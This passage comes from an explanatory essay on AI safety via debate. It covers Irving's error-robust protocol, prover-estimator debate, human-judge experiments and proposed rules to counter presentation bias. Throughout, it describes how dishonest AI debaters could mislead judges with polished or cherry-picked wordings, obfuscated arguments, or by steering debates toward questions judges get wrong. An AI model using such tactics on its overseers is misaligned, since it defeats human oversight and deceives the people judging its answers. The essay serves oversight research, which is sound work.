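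This makes human bias a problem for the ideal computation as well as for the shortcut. In a comment on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers discuss their work, Irving divided the safety of debate into two questions: whether the full computation would give safe answers, even when slightly perturbed, and whether training by debate produces one of those answers. If people are systematically biased, he wrote, the full computation can fail to give safe answers before the question about training even arises.

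Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers how to relax the assumption that the judge is always right. He assumes instead that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones, since developers can perhaps deal with known errors in other ways. He then describes a debate in which Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true and Bob tries to show that it's false. Bob may also choose a set of questions to reject, up to a fraction ε of all questions, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

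Bob's power to overwrite answers represents the worst possible placement of the judge's errors. If Alice can still win when he overwrites the answers she most needs, her argument doesn't depend on any small set of judgments being right. Irving concludes that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if some argument for her statement is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. He is less sure what happens when the debaters' abilities are limited.

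In the mix of questions above, a presentation bias of 0.37 changed a huge panel's verdict from right to wrong on about 9% of questions, so it would add about 0.09 to ε in this framework. A bias of 0.1 would add about 0.02.

A low error rate on ordinary wordings doesn't protect a judge from a debater who can choose among many wordings. Wording affects the judge's answer, so each wording of a claim is effectively a separate question. Suppose that 1% of wordings, chosen at random, mislead the judge. A debater who writes 100 versions then has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of producing at least one misleading version, and can use it if they recognize it. With 500 versions, the chance is over 99%.

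### Steering toward the bad questions

Irving calls the rule misleading as he first states it, because a fraction of questions means nothing until someone specifies which questions to count. They could be the questions people normally get, which he calls a natural distribution, or the questions the judge receives once trained debaters play well. People might be wrong on only 1% of the natural distribution, while the debaters learn to end most of their debates on questions from that 1%.

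Developers can at least observe which questions reach the judge from the behavior of the trained debaters. They may not know the natural distribution of questions. Whichever distribution they choose, they are still assuming that people are right about nearly all the questions in it.

Roger Dearnaley, commenting on Irving's post, argued that a single error rate is too simple to describe human judgment. Tired or rushed people make mostly random mistakes, while people who are being manipulated err in a predictable direction. Presentation bias also causes errors in a predictable direction, since it favors whoever writes better.

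Wei Dai, who writes about philosophical problems in AI safety, raised two objections. The first is that nobody can check ε by experiment, because many of the questions we'd want to debate have no known answers to compare with people's judgments.

The second concerns which arguments could survive Bob's rejections. Dai imagines replacing the human judge with a perfect oracle for the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alice wants to show that one program stops. The oracle's answers about this program and closely related ones would settle the matter, but they are a tiny fraction of its answers about all possible programs. Bob can therefore overwrite every relevant answer without exceeding his limit, and Alice loses even though she is right. Dai assumes that Bob chooses what to reject after seeing the question, as in the version of the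 protocol Irving spells out, and adds that the analogy may not be very relevant.

Irving replied to the first objection. When more time or more expert judges would give better answers, developers can compare those answers with ordinary judgments to learn something about ε, provided they know the distribution of questions. Otherwise, they could raise ε until debate stops being useful for the task, then lower it a little. He conceded that this second option "isn't amazing". It would give developers the largest margin for error that keeps debate useful, but that might not be large enough to be safe.

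His reply doesn't address the halting example. One possible answer is that the example depends on counting all programs. Suppose Alice's argument depends on 200 judgments, and ε is 1%. If there are a million questions in the distribution, Bob can overwrite 10,000 answers, including all 200. If the distribution covers only 5,000 questions about the topic under debate, he can overwrite 50, and Alice may still have enough left to support her argument. So the rule is more useful with a narrow distribution, but developers then have to know that people are reliable within each narrow topic, which is harder to establish than a low error rate overall.

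In the halting example, Bob's power makes debate useless rather than dangerous, because Alice can't prove either true or false statements. The rule is dangerous if the judge makes more errors than ε allows, because Alice could then find a question that Bob can't safely reject and win with a well-written falsehood.

Bob couldn't list every question he wants to reject, because there would be far too many. Irving suggests making a frozen copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking Cliff whether to reject each question as it comes up. Cliff returns to the same state after every answer, so he can't change his policy to suit the debate. To enforce the limit, the developers would also ask him about a random sample of questions and check how many he rejects. The weakness is that Cliff would have to work out a lot in advance, including which wordings might mislead the judge.

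Dai raised a related worry in the comments on UK AISI's safety argument when he asked what happens if debaters push judges toward kinds of question they have never considered. Irving broadly agreed that this is a problem and hoped for rules under which a debate would report uncertainty when its questions differ too much from the ones people are good at. He added that if the questions that matter differ too much, developers would get fewer useful answers from such a protocol than from less cautious methods, so it wouldn't be competitive. He compared the limits of human judgment to those of Newtonian physics, which began to show long before anyone had a theory to replace it. We might likewise learn where human judgment stops being reliable without knowing the right answers beyond that point.

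### Arguments that survive small errors

Another assumption, called stability, concerns how an argument's parts combine. It comes from attempts to solve a different problem with debate, the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater can break a false argument into many steps so that neither side can find the false step, even if both know it exists.

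Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example with prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it's the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly check that the number isn't prime, so they know at least one of her claims is false. But to find the false claim, Bob would have to factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently. He has to challenge one range, and will probably choose one where Alice is right.

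In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, but he doesn't have to find the false claim. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one simple enough for the human judge to assess. Alice gains only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more if the error is larger.

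Suppose Alice has ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks, his estimate is probably only 10 percentage points too low, so she gains little and the obfuscated argument no longer wins.

Bob can undermine a true argument from Alice, the honest prover, by doubting each part slightly. If the argument needs all ten subclaims to be true, he can give each a 95% chance and say that at most one is false. By his estimates, the whole argument then has only a 50% chance of being right, although he is only 5 points off on each subclaim. Alice can challenge any subclaim, but she gains very little from such a small error.

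Stability rules out arguments of this kind. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of getting the wrong answer, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, however the subclaim errors are correlated. Here ε bounds the chance of error in each subclaim of one argument, not the share of all questions with errors. The argument with ten essential steps has ρ = 10, since a 5% chance of error in each step can add up to a 50% chance of error in the conclusion.

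Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of them do, overturning the majority would require one-sixth of all the studies to be wrong, which is a quarter of the studies in favor. Picking that quarter at random keeps the chance of error in each favorable study as low as possible, at 25%, while the conclusion is certain to fail. So ρ is about 4, whether there are 30 studies or 3,000. If each study had a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion would change at most 4% of the time.

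The paper's July 2026 revision acknowledges an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, caused by the preprint's definition of stability. That definition limited changes in conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is true given the others. The new definition limits changes in each subclaim's overall probability.

Under the corrected theorem, an honest prover wins if she has a stable argument and can answer all of its subclaims correctly. Even if the argument is unstable, an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover from gaining, on average, by lying. The estimator doesn't need much more computing power than the dishonest prover. Stability is therefore necessary for debate to be useful but not for it to be safe. According to UK AISI, a debate on an unstable question would return no answer, though this wouldn't be much use if many important questions were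 unstable. Barnes was pessimistic on a similar point in 2020. *Debate update* argues that debate may let people verify arguments that are small or that stay correct unless they have many flaws, but that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

But the theorem doesn't protect against a biased judge. It defines the right answer in terms of the oracle, so if fluent prose leads the judge to accept a claim, that claim counts as correct. Bob's best strategy is then to predict what the judge will say, bias included. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they want protocols that reduce systematic errors in human input, but leave this to future work.

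Stability limits how much a small error by the judge can grow on its way to the conclusion. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyzes debates where the judge's answers are partly random, and it assumes a related condition, that the underlying computation is K-Lipschitz. This means that if the probability of each of the judge's answers shifts by a small amount, the probability of the conclusion shifts by at most K times as much. A presentation bias of 0.1 shifts the probability of a single judge's answer by at most 4 percentage points, so with K = 5 it could shift the conclusion by at most 20 points. With K = 25 the limit would be 100 points, so the condition would guarantee nothing.

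Errors can also grow from one level of the debate to the next. If every step of an argument has ρ = 4 and the judge is wrong on 1% of the simplest claims, the error rate is at most 4% after one level, 16% after two and 64% after three. The actual rates may be much lower, but stability at each step doesn't guarantee much for a long argument unless the judge is very reliable.

A shared bias can also erase the margin of error in a stable argument. Suppose only a third of studies find a drug effective, but Alice claims that most do. The judge reads a short exchange about each study and decides which way its evidence points, with 80% accuracy. On average, the judge will count 80% of the favorable studies and 20% of the unfavorable ones as favorable, or 40% of the total, so Alice loses. Now suppose Alice writes better than Bob, which biases the judge toward her by b = 0.37 in every exchange. The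 judge will then count 89% of the favorable studies and 32% of the unfavorable ones as favorable, or about 51% of the total, so Alice's false claim narrowly wins. With b = 0.1, the total would be 43% and she would still lose.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest treating two types of claim separately. For mathematical claims, which tend to depend on every step, debaters could write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Good prose would then make no difference to the result. Prover-estimator debate would handle claims that depend on a lot of uncertain evidence, such as whether a drug works. Those claims are more likely to be stable, but they depend more on a human reader's judgment.

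## What do debate experiments show, and which rules would protect the judge?

Debate experiments with human judges give a rough idea of how often people reach the right verdict. They show much less about how strongly a better-written argument can pull a judge toward the wrong one, because in most of the experiments the two debaters wrote about equally well.

### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

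In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) needed debaters who knew more than the judge, so they used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Because the stories were invented, general knowledge was little help. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, with a debater arguing for each. Most of the debaters were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could comment after each round and chose when to end the debate.

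The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for a randomly chosen answer and so is wrong half the time. Consultancy is meant as a worst case of ordinary human feedback, where a person rates one AI system's answer without help.

Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which was not a detectable difference. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much evidence as the people did, and it was bad at defending wrong answers, which made consultancy easier to judge.

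*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question with a stronger AI system, GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and an AI model that hadn't read the story picked the most persuasive. Each debater had three turns of at most 150 words, and the two wrote simultaneously. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. Judges who could ask the debaters questions did no better than judges who only read the transcript.

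The models are old, but the experiments are still good evidence that an informed opponent helps human judges. They don't show that judges can resist better writing, because Khan and colleagues had copies of the same model argue both sides, so any advantage in style would mostly have canceled out.

### Did persuasiveness help the honest side more?

In a tournament of 20 AI debaters, Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness by how often each debater won, whether it was defending the right or wrong answer. Debaters won more often when they had the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. When copies of the same model debated each other, judges were more accurate if the model was more persuasive. In consultancy, where a single adviser argues without an opponent, more persuasive advisers made judges less accurate. Persuasive skill therefore seems to help judges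 only when the debater faces an opponent.

However, the judges in the tournament were AI models. The human judges read debates by only one strong debater, so their results can't show whether they would have been less accurate with a weaker one. The more persuasive debaters also used more and longer genuine quotations, so much of their skill may have been in choosing evidence. If debaters became more persuasive only by writing smoother prose, the honest side might not gain an advantage.

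Michael and colleagues saw a similar trend with human judges. When skilled people argued instead of GPT-4, the judges' accuracy was higher in debate (84% versus 78%) and lower in consultancy (74% versus 80%), but neither difference was statistically significant.

Honest debaters may have another advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that AI models were most persuasive when they defended positions they believed, and presents this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But this protects the judge only if the model's beliefs are true, because a confidently mistaken model would have the same advantage when defending its mistake.

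### Why judges got it wrong

Michael and colleagues read the debates in which the judge chose the wrong answer and labeled the causes, often giving one debate several labels. These were some of the labels for the human debates:

| Cause | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| Honest debater failed to use important evidence | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% |
| Dishonest debater played to a false intuition | 29% |
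| Judge stopped after one round | 25% |
| Judge relied on superficial behavior | 13% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% |

The percentages fit a total of 24 wrong verdicts, so the last row represents two debates. In a similar analysis, Khan and colleagues also found that the most common problem was a weak case from the honest side, usually because it chose poor quotations.

Style may affect judges in ways that debate transcripts don't show. A researcher can see from a transcript that the honest debater left out a quotation, but not that the judge found one paragraph slightly easier to believe. Judges can't reliably report this either, just as the students in the original rhyme experiment couldn't. Some judges who "missed" a clear argument may have done so because it was badly written.

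The early stopping is surprising because judges lost very little by continuing. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who gave the correct answer 80% could offset the penalty for another round by raising that to 83%. Even so, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came after a single round, before either debater could respond to the other's opening.

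### Judges who start with an opinion

Judges often have strong prior opinions about real questions, unlike questions about an unfamiliar science-fiction story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment on claims about COVID-19, with judges who held either mainstream or skeptical views. Among the mainstream judges, debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. Debate helped the skeptics less, though it made them less overconfident.

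Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, and used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate (p = 0.028), and consultancy didn't help. But 57.6% is modest with only two answers to choose from, and the percentages are consistent with a sample of 92 judges, too few to show that they did better than guessing. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but they report p = 1.0 for that change, so it is no evidence of a benefit.

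Judges did far better in the experiments with a hidden story than in this one. The studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that the story gave both sides something the judge could trust.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied what happens when judges know which answer the AI system prefers. They gave 106 people 48 difficult questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question and learned that most but not all such answers were right (75% were). They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4.

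The list didn't help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Anyone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many had looked for something that contradicted the answer, found nothing, and taken this as confirmation. When GPT-4 was wrong, legal, medical and language experts thought only 39% of the points on its list would have led a non-expert toward the right answer.

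In an earlier experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues showed some participants a short AI-written argument for each of the two answers. These participants scored 73%, those who saw no such arguments scored 69%, and the AI system alone scored 75%. Neither side could reply, so this wasn't a full debate.

These results suggest caution in interpreting the debate experiments. An adviser who is wrong half the time is easy to improve on, but real AI systems are usually right more often. According to the paper, there was no known published test in which a method like debate helped human judges do better than they did by consulting a leading AI model that chose its own answer.

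The experiments by Recchia and colleagues didn't vary style, but they suggest how a small effect of style could grow. If good writing makes a judge lean slightly toward one side after the opening statements, and the judge then reads the rest of the debate looking for support for that side, the judge might become convinced. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### The closest experiment to a test of style

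Liu and colleagues came closest to testing whether presentation can decide a debate. They built debates from four detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote only one side's later turns in one of four ways, by making them longer, adding jargon, adding logical fallacies, or presenting the evidence so that an early impression would stick. The altered side was right in half of the rewritten debates, so they could separate the effect of the rewriting from the effect of being right.

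Each of 369 people judged one debate, with a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the altered side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four kinds of rewriting ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

If the debates were otherwise evenly balanced, a shift of 8.6 points corresponds to a bias of b = 0.22 in the previous section's model, with an interval from about 0.07 to 0.36. If the evidence alone would make judges right 80% of the time, that bias would lower their accuracy to about 73%.

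But this doesn't measure b cleanly, because the longer arguments included an additional reason, the fallacies changed the reasoning, and the technique for creating an early impression changed where evidence appeared. Only the jargon left the content unchanged. Its estimated effect was 7.2 points, with an interval from about −4 to 18. Jargon makes text harder to read, so if the effect is real, it's an example of wording that persuades without being easy to process.

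The researchers also kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges toward the altered side and none away from it. This probably made the average effect larger than for ordinary rewrites. But a debater trained to win would also select persuasive wording, so the larger figure may be more relevant.

The first speaker seemed to have an advantage. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, each story kept the same speaking order throughout, so these figures compare two stories with two others. The first speaker won about 60% of the time in both pairs, which makes an order effect plausible, but four stories are too few to be sure. The figures also imply that judges were right only about half the time overall, so the debates were close, and a presentation bias matters most in close debates.

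No published experiment appears to have made one side of a debate easier to read, kept its content the same, and measured how human judges voted. The central question about processing fluency and debate therefore has no direct test. The experiments also leave out several features of a real contest:

- **Training against the judge.** Khan and colleagues selected arguments using an AI model's preferences, but nobody trained debaters for many rounds on the verdicts of the human judges. Carro and colleagues cite recent work in which debaters trained with a weaker AI judge improved its accuracy on mathematical questions but also learned to exploit it.
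- **Long exchanges.** Human debates in the 2023 study lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and Khan and colleagues limited transcripts to 900 words. A long exchange gives debaters more chances to repeat a claim and makes it easier for a judge to tire.
- **Claims that no quotation can settle.** Forecasts, causal explanations and judgments about risk often have no source text that both sides accept.

Michael and colleagues raise a further possibility, that a winning strategy for dishonest debaters exists and their human debaters didn't find it.

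### Rules that might protect the judge

Most protective rules make the judge read more or give the debaters less freedom. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name biased judgment and limited attention as two of the five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI in *AI alignment is a human problem*. A rule that reduces bias can easily make the attention problem worse.

**Verified quotations** are the best-supported safeguard. Khan and colleagues gave AI judges only quotations, only arguments, or both. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, so the debaters' arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest side. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiments because they make debates more natural for people to read.

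A genuine quotation can still mislead if it leaves out the next sentence. In the 2023 study, human advisers quoted slightly more of the story per round than pairs of debaters did, yet judges were less accurate with the advisers. Quotations seem to work best when an opponent can supply what is missing. The rule's main drawback is that it limits debate to questions with a trusted source. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a member of the New York University team said that DeepMind researchers had tried debate on questions without a source text, using weaker AI models as judges, and had not found a benefit.

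**Requiring another round** takes little extra effort. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one round after the opening, and another whenever they change their minds. About a third of the wrong verdicts in their debates came from judges who didn't wait in one of these two cases. But the extra round also gives the dishonest side another turn, and Khan and colleagues found that AI judges' accuracy didn't improve beyond one or two rounds.

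Debate's supporters usually propose protecting the judge by letting the opponent point out empty rhetoric. When someone asked the speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* whether rewarding wins would teach models to manipulate, he answered that we have to rely on the other debater to expose it, and that judges could reject arguments from debaters who clearly weren't acting in good faith. Irving's protocol for systematic errors goes further by letting the opponent overrule some of the judge's answers.

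The evidence that such objections would work is weak. In the detective experiment, the 88 judges who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, and people who have just voted against a side may be more willing to call it biased. The experiment also didn't test objections directly, because the opponent's turns were fixed and never mentioned the rhetoric.

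A liar can also call a true claim empty rhetoric, so a better rule might require the accuser to restate the claim in plain words. If Bob writes that "a forensic reconstruction of opportunity implicates the gardener", Alice could reply that this means only that the gardener was in the house, as was everyone else. The judge can check that restatement, but in a 150-word turn it would use about 20 words that Alice could have spent on evidence.

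**Rewriting both sides in one neutral style** would address the problem more directly. An AI system outside the debate would rewrite every turn in the same plain prose, so neither debater could gain from better writing. No debate experiment seems to have tested this. Word limits are a crude version of the same rule. Khan and colleagues rejected arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150 after finding that an AI judge favored longer ones.

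Rewriting could change an argument's content. A rewriter aiming for simple sentences may delete a qualification that the honest side's case depends on, so each debater would need the right to correct the new version. Rewriting would also remove information carried by style, such as a tone that reflects how sure the writer is. Even in neutral prose, a complicated truth is harder to grasp than a simple falsehood. Debaters might also learn to write for the rewriter instead of the judge.

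**Showing judges several paraphrases** would make it harder for a debater to win with one lucky wording. But repetition could make the claim more believable to a judge who reads them all, so it would be better to give each judge on a panel a different paraphrase. Suppose m = 0.3 and the dishonest side has gained b = 0.25 by choosing the best of 100 wordings. A panel of 101 judges who all read that wording would be right about 66% of the time. If each judge read an independent paraphrase with no advantage on average, the panel would be right about 99% of the time. This works only for advantages that paraphrasing removes, so it wouldn't help against a debater who wins by making many claims.

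**Feedback training** lets judges practice on debates with known answers. Michael and colleagues told judges the right answer after every debate. Khan and colleagues gave no feedback after the initial training, but kept only 21 of their 30 judges, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. The two studies used different debaters, so comparing them doesn't show whether feedback helps.

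Practice could also teach judges to distrust good writing if the dishonest side writes better in most practice debates, and this would hurt honest debaters who write well. Trainers should give the polished prose to the honest side in half of the debates, so that judges learn to ignore it. Even then, the color experiments by Silva and colleagues suggest that people may not apply the lesson to a kind of ease they didn't practice on. Training also needs questions with known answers, as paying judges for accuracy does.

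### An experiment that swaps the styles

An experiment could measure the bias by giving the better prose first to one side and then to the other. The balanced design that Liu and colleagues used is a good template, with changes that keep the content fixed:

1. Choose 200 questions that have known answers and a source text, and that judges can't answer without help.
2. Have two AI debaters argue each question, and reduce each turn to a list of its claims and quotations.
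3. Write every turn in two styles from that list. The polished version uses short sentences, common words and familiar phrases, while the awkward version uses nested sentences and rarer words. Both contain the same claims and quotations and have the same length.
4. Ask readers who don't know the purpose to list the claims in each version, and rewrite any pair whose lists differ.
5. Combine the turns into four transcripts per question: both sides polished, both awkward, only the honest side polished, and only the dishonest side polished.
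6. Show each judge one transcript at random, vary which side comes first, and record the verdict, the judge's confidence and the reading time.

The two transcripts with unequal styles give the bias. If the honest side wins a share P₁ of debates when it has the polished prose and P₂ when its opponent does, then P₁ = Φ(m + b) and P₂ = Φ(m − b), so

b = ½ [Φ⁻¹(P₁) − Φ⁻¹(P₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ and turns a share back into a distance on the bell curve. If the honest side won 85% and 75% of the time, b would be about 0.18.

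Swapping the advantage doubles the gap between the two versions, so the experiment needs fewer verdicts. For an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.1 when m = 0.84, it needs about 800 independent verdicts on each version, while an experiment that polishes only one side needs about 3,000. Four judges for each of the 800 transcripts would provide enough. Paying judges for these 3,200 verdicts would cost at most $16,000 at the rate Liu and colleagues paid, $4.50 plus a possible 50 cents.

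The transcripts in which both sides write in the same style can show whether clear prose helps judges follow the evidence. If judges are more accurate when both sides are polished than when both are awkward, it does, and a rule that made everyone write awkwardly would do harm. Judges should also answer a few questions about what each side claimed. If they understood the polished side better, some of the measured bias would come from that difference in comprehension, and the remedy would be to help the other side write clearly.

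Researchers could then test each protective rule by repeating the experiment with it. For example, they could let debaters see and reply to the rewritten turns, which would show whether b falls when an opponent points out polished wording. A good rule would lower b without making judges less accurate when the styles match.

Developers need known answers only to separate b from the strength of the evidence. They could also swap the two sides' writing styles on questions that nobody can answer, and count how often the verdict switches with the style. If one group of judges favors Alice when her side is polished and another favors Bob when his is, the developers shouldn't trust either verdict. The check would miss any cue that the rewriting didn't swap, and training a debater on the verdicts would reward it for finding one.
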